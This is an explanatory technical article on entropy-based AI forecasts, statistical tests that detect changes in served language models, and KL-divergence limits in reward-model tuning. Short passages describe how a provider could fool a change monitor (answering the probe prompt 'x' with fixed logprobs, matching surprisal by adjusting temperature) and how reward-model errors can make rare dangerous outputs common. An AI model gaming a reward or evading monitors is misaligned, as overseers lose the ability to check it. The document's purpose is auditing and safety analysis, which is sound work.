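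Real models drift in a milder way. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had base models, which are trained only to predict text, continue human passages for up to 1,024 tokens. The models had up to 72 billion parameters. Their average surprisal stayed level or fell slightly as human text went on, but it rose as their own text went on, an increase that earlier studies had linked to more errors.

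One explanation in the paper is that a model sometimes picks a rare token seen only once in training, and then predicts poorly what should come next. Larger models drifted only slightly less in Wikipedia articles and stories, where a model ten times as large had a mismatch about 11% smaller (a fitted exponent of about −0.05). For computer code, the same increase in size roughly halved the mismatch (an exponent of about −0.3). *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) derives a worst-case bound on the same mismatch, and the bound loosens as texts get longer.

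### Nobody can measure the entropy of human text

The entropy in the scaling law is an extrapolation to infinite model size and data. Liu converts the original value of 1.69 nats per token to about 0.54 bits per character. Most of the other estimates he collected, from text compression and from games in which people guess the next letter, are compatible with about 0.8. But 0.8 bits per character would be about 2.5 nats per token, which is more than Chinchilla's predicted loss. No model's average loss can be lower than the entropy of the text, so either the estimates describe different kinds of text or the conversion between characters and tokens must be wrong.

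In the comments on Barnett's blog post *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a reader objected that E is only the loss that one kind of model could reach on one collection of text. Barnett agreed but replied that E should match the entropy if the range of possible models is wide enough. He conceded that real models would probably fall short of this, for example because they can use only a limited amount of preceding text.

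If the best possible model of this kind stayed 0.05 nats per token above the true entropy, an ideal judge would need at most about 35 tokens to tell its text from human text, and a judge 50 times slower would need at most about 1,760. No amount of computing power would then produce an indistinguishable paper of 5,600 tokens. Such a paper requires a reducible loss of no more than 0.016 nats per token, but the standard error of E in the refit is 0.03, so even an exact measurement of a model's loss could not confirm that the model had reached the target.

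### From a convincing paper to competent research

The argument that a model is competent if its writing can't be told apart from a human's is strongest when the judge can detect any difference, but the forecast uses a judge who misses most differences. Such a judge could accept a paper whose central calculation was wrong, or one that reported an experiment nobody had done. A slower judge makes the test easier to pass, so passing it is weaker evidence of competence.

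One reader of Barnett's post pointed out that most science requires looking at the world, which a model can't do by reading text. Barnett agreed, and said his target was the ability to reason reliably over long sequences, which might not transform science immediately. Another reader doubted that a paper's length is the right measure, since an equation is short but finding it can require keeping many things in mind. Papers are likewise much shorter than the work behind them.

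Another comment was that the average loss can fall without any gain in scientific ability if developers add training text unrelated to science. Barnett accepted that scaling data from scientific text would be better, but said he had none.

He rejected the objection that, because models already predict tokens better than people do, loss cannot indicate human-level reasoning. His method depends on whether people can tell long outputs apart, and a person can recognise bad writing without being able to predict the next word of good writing.

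Later training creates the largest gap between a model's ability and how closely its writing resembles human writing. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning makes a model's text more predictable but raises the model's loss on human text. They suggest this explains how tuned models can write long, coherent answers while base models drift. Tuning therefore improves the writing but makes it less human-like, so k-performance can fall as ability rises.

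Barnett and Besiroglu call their result an upper bound on the computing power needed for human-level performance, since there may be easier ways to reach it than imitating humans. The bound holds only if the scaling law continues, the estimated slowdown is right, and writing a convincing text of the chosen length requires the ability in question.

### What the forecast says, and how it compares with 2026

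Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines the required computing power with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. This is AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The published median is 2029, with a 57% probability of arrival by 2030 and a 10% probability that it arrives after 2084 or never. Epoch AI lowered the computing requirements because the method gives an upper bound on them, and stressed that the forecast is not its overall view.

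The dates are sensitive to the inputs. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) gives 2033 as the interactive model's median. Raising the required length tenfold moved it to 2057, and assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than ideal moved it to 2076. In a separate version of the model, replacing the original scaling law with the refit moved the median from 2054 to 2044.

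Liu used the same basic arithmetic to argue almost the opposite. He calculated that a model able to write a convincing 4,000-word paper would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output, assuming a slowdown of 10 and no improvement in algorithms or prices. He concluded that the first human-level AI would not be a scaled-up GPT.

Someone can accept some of the Direct Approach model's inputs without accepting its conclusion. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* ran the model with estimates of spending and algorithmic progress from forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The model still implied transformative AI by 2070, although the forecasters themselves had given that less than a 20% chance.

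A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* complained that forecasts of this kind treat an upper bound as a complete estimate. Barnett, who wrote the post, replied that his own estimate was separate from the bound and centred on about 10³² operations with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. He had written in his original post that the approach would most likely be useless for forecasting, but that the existing alternatives were probably worse.

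As of October 2026, the forecast can't be scored because its median date has not arrived. Detectors can, however, partly test the link between computing power and resemblance. For a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, the original scaling law gives a reducible loss of about 0.077 nats, so a judge 50 times slower than ideal should need about 1,150 tokens, or more than 800 words. Yet the commercial detectors in Epoch AI's June 2026 test caught almost every plainly prompted passage of about 500 words. Because these detectors are software, the result does not refute a slowdown of 50 for human judges, but it does show that current models, as people normally use them, are far from indistinguishable from human writers over the length of a paper.

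The same test shows why passing for human is weak evidence of ability. The detectors missed many more passages when the models had samples of a human writer's style to copy. Those samples did not make the models better at science, and a model that can do research may have no need to copy anyone's style.

### Do cheap models become as good as expensive ones?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to the gap between rich and poor developers. It compares a model with a fixed training budget of $1,000 to a leading model whose budget starts at the same amount but grows about 3.6-fold each year. For both models, better hardware and algorithms together multiply the computing power per dollar by about 3.9 each year.

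The leading model pulls ahead at first, but the gap in loss then shrinks because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. With the paper's constants, the gap peaks at about 0.20 nats per token after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.088 after 10 years and 0.012 after 20. Gundlach and colleagues divide 2.65 nats, the total evidence a sequential test with 5% error rates needs on average, by this gap. The result is 13 tokens at the peak, 30 after 10 years and 220 after 20. They take this rise to mean that the models are becoming harder to tell apart.

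The test compares how well the two models predict human text, so it does not measure how different the models' own outputs are. Suppose humans answer "Yes" to a question half the time, model A 60% of the time and model B 40%. The two models have the same loss on human answers, so by the formula no number of those answers would tell them apart. But D(A‖B) is 0.081 nats, so about 33 answers from one of the models are enough to tell which one it is.

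The formula also fails on the human answers. Wald's thresholds assume that the text comes from one of the two models, but these answers come from a third source. Each "Yes" moves the total 0.405 nats towards A, and each "No" moves it equally far towards B. The total moves back and forth until it crosses a threshold, after 64 answers on average, and the result then favours one model even though both are equally good. When the difference in loss is small compared with the models' disagreements, both the predicted number of tokens and the 5% error rate are unreliable.

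The outputs would still converge if both models came close enough to human text, because they would then be close to each other. In the paper's projection, both reducible losses fall towards zero. This is a stronger condition than a shrinking difference between the losses, and it requires both developers to keep training their models to imitate the same text.

Even then, usefulness may not converge. If one token in 10,000 depends on arithmetic, and one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.1, their losses differ by only 0.0002 nats per token, but a customer who needs arithmetic would see a large difference. Small differences also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 100 steps without an error 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time.

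Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They show that the leading model keeps its advantage for longer on tasks with several steps, and they are unsure whether their results apply when models learn from trial and error or from text that other models wrote. On benchmarks, models at a fixed price per token had moved closer to the best available scores, but the gap was constant or growing when models were compared by number of parameters. They still conclude that limits on training compute may not be enough to keep advanced abilities from spreading. Falling prices could spread those abilities whether or not the models' losses converge.

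## How many queries show that a served model has changed?

If a service returns logprobs, ten one-token requests before a change and ten after it can reveal a single step of fine-tuning. If it returns only text, detecting coarser changes with ordinary prompts takes hundreds of longer answers. But fifteen one-token answers are often enough if the observer has already found prompts for which the model's top two tokens are almost equally likely. All these numbers are far below what the general theory of testing from samples suggests, because most changes to a model shift many probabilities at once.

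### What samples alone cost

Canonne (2020), in *A Survey on Distribution Testing*, gives the rates for the two situations in which the observer can't compute a likelihood ratio. In identity testing, the observer knows the reference distribution and looks for a TV of at least ε from it. With k possible outputs, being right at least two thirds of the time takes on the order of

√k/ε²

samples. In closeness testing, the observer has only samples from both sources, and needs from each of them on the order of the larger of

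k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε²

No test can beat either rate in the worst case. For a million possible outputs and an ε of 0.1, the formulas give 100,000 samples for identity testing and about 215,000 for closeness testing, leaving out constant factors. Estimating the whole distribution would take on the order of 100 million samples.

The square root comes from the birthday paradox. Suppose P gives 10,000 outputs the same probability, while Q uses only a random half of them and gives each twice that probability. The TV is 0.5, but an observer who doesn't know which half Q uses learns nothing from any single output and has to look at how often outputs repeat. Among 20 samples, the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.02 under P and 0.04 under Q, so there are usually none in either case. Among 1,000 samples, it is about 50 under P and 100 under Q, so the two distributions are easy to tell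 apart.

Closeness testing is harder because the observer has only samples and doesn't know which outputs are common. If two sources differ only in rare outputs, almost all the repeats come from the common outputs they share, and these repeats are misleading. An observer who knows P can discount them.

At these rates, testing whole texts would take far too many samples to be practical. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible texts of 50 tokens. Identity testing would take around 10¹²⁸ samples and closeness testing more than 10¹⁷⁰.

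Most of those texts are gibberish that no model would write, and identity testing is easier when a few outputs have most of the probability. Canonne describes a result by Valiant and Valiant that replaces √k with a quantity calculated from the reference distribution. If a model's entropy is 1 nat per token, its 50-token texts behave roughly like e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) equally likely outputs, so the test still takes tens of billions of samples. If the answer is nearly fixed and the entropy is 0.2 nats per token, there are only about 22,000 typical texts, and a few hundred samples could reveal a large difference.

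Methods that assume more structure have not yet made the general problem practical. Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar (2025), in *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages*, handle strings of unlimited length by discarding the long ones, whose probability falls exponentially with length in the distributions they study. Their sample size includes a term of n/log n, where n is the number of strings left, so it grows almost as fast as n. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, approximate a one-layer transformer with a simpler machine that has a limited number of states. The conversion needs the model's output for every pair of short strings, which is about 10¹⁶ pairs for a vocabulary of 10,000 and strings of up to two tokens.

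### What access to probabilities buys

An observer needs far fewer queries if they can compute each answer's probability under both models. Suppose a service returns the logprobs of the tokens it generates, and the observer has a copy of the reference model P. For each answer x from the service's distribution Q, the observer computes 1 − P(x)/Q(x) and replaces negative values with zero. The mean of these values over Q is exactly the TV between P and Q. Since each value lies between 0 and 1, about 265 answers are enough to estimate the TV to within 0.1 with 99% probability, whether the answers have one token or 50.

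Knowing only the reference model's probabilities helps if the two models differ in how often they produce outputs that are likely under P. It doesn't remove the worst case, because in the birthday example every output has the same probability under P.

The tool Anubis, introduced in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025), relies on such differences to test whether a given model generated most of a set of programs or only a few. Anubis computes each program's probability under the model and sorts the programs into buckets, each covering a factor of two in probability. It does the same with new programs generated by the model, then compares the share of each set that falls in each bucket. Within each bucket, it also checks whether individual programs appear about equally often in both sets.

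Comparing the buckets takes few samples, since 2,000 programs are enough to estimate every cumulative share to within about 3.6 percentage points with 99% probability, however many buckets there are. But the comparison within buckets depends on repeats, so the theoretical guarantee still contains a term of order √k.

Computing the probability of a program takes some work because different token sequences can produce the same text. With GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, at least two token sequences produce "a!=b". Anubis therefore adds up the probabilities of alternative sequences over short stretches of text.

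Three small models each wrote 2,000 solutions to each of 164 Python problems. Canonne and colleagues then mixed solutions from the model under test with solutions from another model. Anubis distinguished between sets with at least 90% of solutions from the tested model and sets with at most 30%, with an AUROC above 0.9. Two thousand solutions per problem is far fewer than the worst case requires, but still a lot for routine monitoring.

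### Comparing answers with one another

An observer without any probabilities can measure how similar the answers are. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, starts from a kernel, a function that gives a similarity score to any two answers. It is

MMD = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q)

MMD is zero if the two distributions are identical. One kernel for the "Yes" question equals 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Two answers from P match with probability 0.5, two from Q with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.5, so the MMD is 0.02. With long texts, this kernel is useless at realistic sample sizes because hardly any two answers are identical.

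The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down" agree at three of four positions, if each word is one token. The MMD with this kernel therefore compares only how often each token appears at each position, not how the tokens combine. If P outputs "aa" or "bb" and Q outputs "ab" or "ba", each with probability 1/2, the TV is 1 but the Hamming MMD is zero.

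Random variation makes the estimated MMD differ from zero even when nothing has changed. A permutation test shows how large the MMD can get by chance. The observer pools the answers, then repeatedly shuffles them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the MMD. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the original one. If the sources are identical, the original grouping is equivalent to a random shuffle, so a p-value of 5% or less comes up at most about 5% of the time, whatever the distribution is.

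A permutation test also needs enough samples for small p-values to be possible. With three answers from each source, there are 20 ways to split the six answers between the sources. Swapping the two groups leaves the MMD unchanged, so at least two of the 20 splits give the observed value, and the p-value can't fall below 10%.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied the Hamming MMD to language models in *Model Equality Testing*. They sampled continuations of up to 50 tokens for 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, with an average of ten samples per passage. They compared the original versions of five models with watermarked and quantised versions. Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. With a type I error of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%. Its power was much lower against 16-bit versions, the mildest change.

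The test also detected fine-tuning when its prompts were unrelated to the training data. After Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on computer code for 42 steps, the test on Wikipedia passages already had a power above 50%. A small set of unrelated prompts can work because changing a model's parameters for one purpose tends to affect its answers to everything else.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (each one provider's version of one model) from nine companies, covering four Llama models. The test flagged 11 as different from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's version as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. According to the paper, no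 provider learned of the results before publication.

### One token and its logprobs

Repeating such an audit every hour would be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reduces the prompt to the letter "x" and the answer to a single token. It uses the logprobs returned with that token, usually for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

A logprob contains far more information than a sampled token. In the earlier example, telling a "Yes" probability of 0.5 from 0.51 took about 54,100 answers. The two logprobs differ by 0.02, so if repeated requests give logprobs with a standard deviation of 0.01, a dozen requests before the change and a dozen after are enough to detect it with 1% error rates.

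Logprobs do vary between identical requests. Servers process requests in batches and on different hardware, which changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. Logprob tracking treats each value as a noisy measurement and compares averages:

S = average over tokens of |mean logprob before − mean logprob after|

If a token is missing from one response's list, the method gives it the lowest logprob in that list. A permutation test on S then gives the p-value.

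To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark made up of 58 slightly altered variants of a model. The variants are made by fine-tuning the model for 1 to 512 steps, adding random noise to its parameters or removing some of them. They applied TinyChange to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and compared logprob tracking with Model Equality Testing and with accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Each test used ten samples per prompt from each version. The costs in the table are for hourly sampling at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

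| Method | AUROC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage is the lower cost. The $0.14 a year covers one request an hour, so collecting the ten new samples for a test takes ten hours. Collecting ten new samples every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

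Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly for more than four months. They compared each day's logprobs with the previous day's and flagged a change only if S exceeded 1 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means that the average token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7, so this rule excludes the tiny changes that the method can detect on the benchmark. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. No provider confirmed a specific change, although Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly.

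Checking only the first token can miss some changes, such as a setting that only shortens long answers. A provider could also recognise the prompt "x" and always return the same logprobs for it. The main limitation is that only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, or 23%, returned logprobs.

### Prompts with two equally likely answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get close to the same sensitivity using only output tokens and carefully chosen prompts. They based their method, B3IT, on a calculation of how detectability depends on temperature.

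The Fisher information measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to a small change in its parameters, relative to the random variation in the outputs. For a change of size ε, the KL divergence is approximately ε²I/2, where I is the Fisher information for that kind of change. To keep both errors at 1%, the best test needs about

n = (4.65/ε)²/I

queries. The number 4.65 is the sum of the two margins of 2.326 standard deviations used earlier.

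Chauvin and colleagues call I a squared signal-to-noise ratio. For a model that applies softmax at temperature T, it simplifies to

I = (variance of the score changes)/T²

Each token's score change is the rate at which its score responds to the parameter change, and the variance weights each token by its probability. The variance appears because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

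Now suppose only two tokens matter, and their score changes differ by d. If the more likely one has probability p, the variance is p(1 − p)d². When the top score is ahead by a gap g, the other token's probability at low temperature is about e^(−g/T), so

I ≈ d² × e^(−g/T)/T²

This goes to zero as T does, because the exponential shrinks faster than 1/T² grows. When the scores are tied, p is 1/2 at every T and I = d²/(4T²), which grows without limit as T goes to zero. The same split holds for any number of tokens and almost every kind of parameter change.

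The table shows how many answers an observer who knows both distributions needs to detect, with 1% errors, a 0.01 change in the gap between the two scores.

| Temperature | Scores tied before the change | Scores 0.1 apart before the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 866,000 | 868,000 |
| 0.05 | 2,170 | 5,560 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 770,000 |
| 0.001 | 7 | about 10⁴⁴ |

At a temperature of 0.001, the model answers the tied prompt with each of the two tied tokens half the time before the change, and almost always with the same one afterwards. Seven identical answers would therefore be unlikely without a change. The model answers the other prompt with the same token before and after the change.

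Exact ties should almost never happen, but Chauvin and colleagues find many prompts, which they call border inputs, that behave like ties. They attribute these to rounding and to the same variation between requests that affects logprobs. A real change therefore shows up only if it is larger than this variation, however low the temperature.

B3IT finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It then collects 50 reference answers for each of five border inputs. Each later check collects three new answers per prompt, measures their TV distance from the reference answers, and averages it over the five prompts.

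Using several prompts reduces false alarms. If a border input still gives two tokens with equal probability, three answers will be identical a quarter of the time, which looks like a change. The chance of this happening for all five prompts at once is about 0.1%.

On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for a full check every hour. At the same cost, Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 reached 0.61, and reaching 0.88 cost $67. B3IT's AUROC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87.

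Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 inexpensive endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after 1,000 prompts and on 76% after 2,000. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another, so each model needs its own search.

They monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list of 93 once a day for 23 days. Eight showed lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, where the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

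B3IT depends on a low temperature, so it can't work as designed on models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.7, where customers can't set one.

### Using a local copy of the model

An observer with a copy of the reference model can get more evidence from each answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a rank-based test that Zhu and colleagues proposed the same year. For each prompt, the observer queries the service only once, generates typically 100 answers with the local copy, and orders them all by how highly the copy ranks their tokens. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any of the 101 places. If its answers take the lower places too often over many prompts, the service probably runs something else.

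DiFR removes most of the randomness by giving the service and the observer the same seed, the number from which a program generates its random numbers. Suppose a program answers "Yes" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below the model's probability of "Yes". Two models with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.51 then give different answers only when the number falls between these values. If the arithmetic is exact, one mismatch proves that the models differ, and 459 answers have a 99% chance of including one. Without a shared seed, the observer would need 54,100 answers.

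Most serving software uses a different procedure with the same property. It adds a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The observer repeats the calculation with the same seed. If the service's token differs from the observer's, DiFR records how far the total for the service's token falls below the highest total.

Rounding makes unaltered copies of a model disagree too, though on fewer than 2% of tokens. The observer therefore averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with scores from trusted hardware. In experiments on three models with up to 30 billion parameters, detecting 4-bit quantisation took a few hundred tokens. When only the model's stored record of earlier tokens was quantised, to 8 bits, detection typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

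A shared seed also makes cheating harder. Without one, an observer could check the average surprisal of the answers under the reference model. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of quantised models until this average matched. The check then performed near chance, but DiFR, which uses the shared seed, still detected the quantisation.

At temperature 0, the program uses no random numbers, so anyone with the public weights can replay a service's answers. At higher temperatures, the service has to let the observer set or learn the seed. A cooperative provider could also send a compressed version of the model's internal state for each token, and two tokens would then be enough to detect 4-bit quantisation.

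### False alarms from repeated tests

All these tests limit the chance of a false alarm in a single comparison. A test with a 1% false alarm rate that runs every hour on an unchanged service produces about 88 false alarms a year.

One remedy is to divide the permitted error by the number of tests. To keep the yearly chance of a false alarm to 1%, an hourly test should then raise an alarm only when its p-value is below about one in a million. A permutation test with ten samples from each period cannot produce a p-value that small. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 samples into two equal groups, so the smallest possible p-value is about one in 92,000.

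The live studies used stricter rules of thumb instead. Logprob tracking's threshold of 12 standard deviations makes false alarms rare if the logprobs vary in a regular way, but it doesn't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate. For B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the average TV stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long.

An anytime-valid test keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit no matter how often the observer checks the results. The indefinite watch described earlier is one example. It requires knowing Q, but a similar test needs only samples.

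Suppose the observer wants to know whether a service has started refusing more requests. The observer sends each new prompt to both the service and a copy of the old model, and keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises by 36% if only the service refuses, falls by 36% if only the old model refuses, and otherwise stays the same. When nothing has changed, a rise and a fall are equally likely, so the average score stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%.

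If the refusal rate rises from 5% to 10%, the score grows by an average of 0.0091 nats per prompt, and the alarm comes after about 500 prompts. Changing the score by 20% each time instead of 36% delays the alarm to about 630 prompts. A poor choice of percentage makes the test slower but never raises the limit on false alarms.

The test also takes longer to detect a change that comes after a long period without one. While both models refuse 5% of requests, the score shrinks by about 0.0065 nats per prompt on average, because a 36% rise followed by a 36% fall leaves it lower than it started. After 1,000 such prompts, detecting the same change takes about 1,200 more. A CUSUM chart, which the logprob tracking paper suggests as a possible improvement, avoids this by never letting the running total of evidence fall below zero. It responds faster to a late change, but will eventually raise a false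 alarm if it runs forever, so the observer has to choose an acceptable average time between false alarms.

Some faults affect only part of a service's traffic. Chauvin and colleagues mention bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak but went undetected for weeks. If the other requests ran normally, the TV between normal and actual output was at most 0.16, however bad the affected answers were. A check of 15 requests would have included two or three affected ones on average.

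### Different, and different in a way that matters

A sufficiently sensitive test will flag changes that no user would notice. One of the 37 suspected changes found by logprob tracking altered only the text of the tokens, not their probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues attributed it to a superficial change in the tokenizer. Karvonen and colleagues found that two honest ways of running the same model, with different software, could differ about as much as the 8-bit quantisation they wanted to detect. They excluded one from their usual baseline and wrote that users have to decide which differences are acceptable.

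The size of a difference is only a rough guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found that the MMD between endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy on programming problems. In some of the pairs with a large MMD and a small gap, both endpoints failed almost every problem, so a benchmark would give them similar scores, but one wrote plausible incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

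A small difference can also matter a lot. If a service starts giving dangerous advice in response to one prompt in 10,000 and otherwise stays the same, the TV over ordinary prompts is at most 0.0001. The sensitive tests might still detect the update, because retraining usually changes answers to unrelated prompts too. But they would flag a harmless update in the same way.

An observer could instead test whether the TV is below one level or above a higher one, but for general distributions this takes almost as many samples as there are possible outputs, according to Canonne. Choosing one behaviour and testing whether it has changed by more than an acceptable amount takes far fewer samples. In the refusal example, the observer can adjust the running score so that its average doesn't grow unless the refusal rate has risen by more than two percentage points. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% then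 takes about 1,390 prompts, nearly three times as many as before, but an alarm now means that refusals have increased by more than the observer is willing to accept.

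## What does a limit on KL divergence guarantee about a tuned model?

A limit on the KL divergence between a tuned model and the model it started from gives weak protection against rare outputs becoming common. If the limit is 1.84 nats per answer, tuning can raise the rate of an event from 1 in 1,000 answers to about 36%. Choosing the best of 16 answers from the original model also keeps the divergence within 1.84 nats, but it can raise the rate of the same event only to 1.6%. KL divergence also tends to rise with forgetting, though less reliably than the first results suggested.

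### The penalty and its optimum

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes errors, which may be larger on text unlike the answers it learned from. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the main purpose of a KL penalty is to limit the damage from these errors by keeping the tuned model close to the original.

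Let P be the tuned model and Q the reference model, usually the one from which training started. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × D(P‖Q)

where the developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty. To find the optimum, multiply each answer's probability under Q by e^(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the answer's reward, and divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P*(x) = Q(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

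Substituting this into the objective gives, for any P,

average reward − β × D(P‖Q) = β ln Z − β × D(P‖P*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on P. The second is largest when D(P‖P*) is zero, which happens only if P equals P*.

Suppose the reference model answers "Yes" half the time, and the reward is 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". With β = 1, the optimal model answers "Yes" with probability 0.73, at a divergence of 0.11 nats. With β = 0.1, the probability rises to 0.99995 and the divergence to 0.69 nats. Two answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, and an answer that the reference model never gives still has probability zero.

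### Per answer or per token

By the chain rule, the KL divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. A divergence of 1.84 nats for a 300-token answer therefore averages about 0.006 nats per token, so a limit is easy to misread without knowing whether it applies per answer or per token.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that most of the fine-tuning runs it examined stayed within 0.3 nats per token of their starting model. Over a 200-token answer, that allows up to 60 nats. A limit of K nats lets any event with a probability of at least e^(−K) become certain, so a model tuned within 60 nats could always give an answer that the starting model gives once in 10²⁶ attempts. The runs were not that extreme, but their safety and helpfulness scores fell as the divergence per token grew.

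### The divergence of best-of-n

A developer can also raise the reward without training. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward.

To calculate the divergence, let u be the share of the reference's answers that score lower than a given answer. If there are no ties and no single answer has a noticeable probability, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for answers from the reference. The largest of n such values is below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n × u^(n−1). This density is also the ratio of an answer's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the reference. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

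D = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n when u is the largest of n draws. For n = 16, the divergence is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. It grows slowly with n, reaching about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula is only an upper bound when the number of possible answers is finite, although researchers had often treated it as exact for language models. One can draw an answer by drawing u and then looking up the answer at that rank, so by the data processing inequality, the divergence between answers cannot exceed the divergence between ranks.

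The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely answer. For n = 16, that factor is 480, so the formula is nearly exact if no answer has a probability above 1 in 100,000. It can be far off for short answers. If the reference gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise, best-of-16 almost always gives the good one, and the true divergence is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84.

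### What can happen to a rare event

Now compare the best-of-16 procedure with a bare limit of 1.84 nats. Suppose some event, such as an answer containing dangerous advice, has probability p under the reference. If it has probability q under the tuned model, the data processing inequality requires

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ 1.84

A tuned model can reach the largest q that satisfies this by making every answer in the event more likely by the same factor and scaling down the rest.

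With best-of-16, the event can happen only if it occurs in at least one of the 16 draws. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, which is at most 16p.

| Probability under the reference | Highest with a limit of 1.84 nats | Highest with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 0.36 | 0.016 |
| One in a million | 0.17 | 0.000016 |

The two columns are similar for common events but differ by orders of magnitude for rare ones. Even a limit as low as 0.02 nats, which lets the probability of "Yes" rise only from 0.5 to 0.6, allows a one-in-a-thousand event to become about twelve times as likely.

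How close training comes to these maximums depends on the reward. With the KL penalty, the probability of the one-in-a-thousand event rises to 36% if the reward model mistakenly scores it 6.3β above every other answer. With best-of-16, the probability is at most 1.6%, however large the mistake.

### Limiting the ratio instead

Best-of-16 is safer here because it limits the density ratio P(x)/Q(x). The max-divergence is the logarithm of this ratio's largest value. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a kind of agent built around such a limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates it with the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash.

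A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the reference's possible actions by reward and draws one from the top 10%, keeping their relative probabilities. Every action therefore becomes either ten times as likely or impossible. MIRI notes that if the actions have a cost that is never negative, the expected cost is at most ten times the reference's. This holds even if nobody knows what the cost is. *When to use quantilization* recounts Taylor's proof that, for a given limit on the density ratio, no other method achieves a higher expected reward.

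A 1/16-quantilizer has the same ratio limit as best-of-16, which is 16, but its answers beat a fresh answer from the reference 97% of the time, compared with 94% for best-of-16. Its KL divergence is also higher, at ln 16, or 2.77 nats, compared with 1.84 nats for best-of-16. A quantilizer limited to 1.84 nats would win only 92% of the time. So a quantilizer wins more often than best-of-n under the same ratio limit, but less often under the same KL limit.

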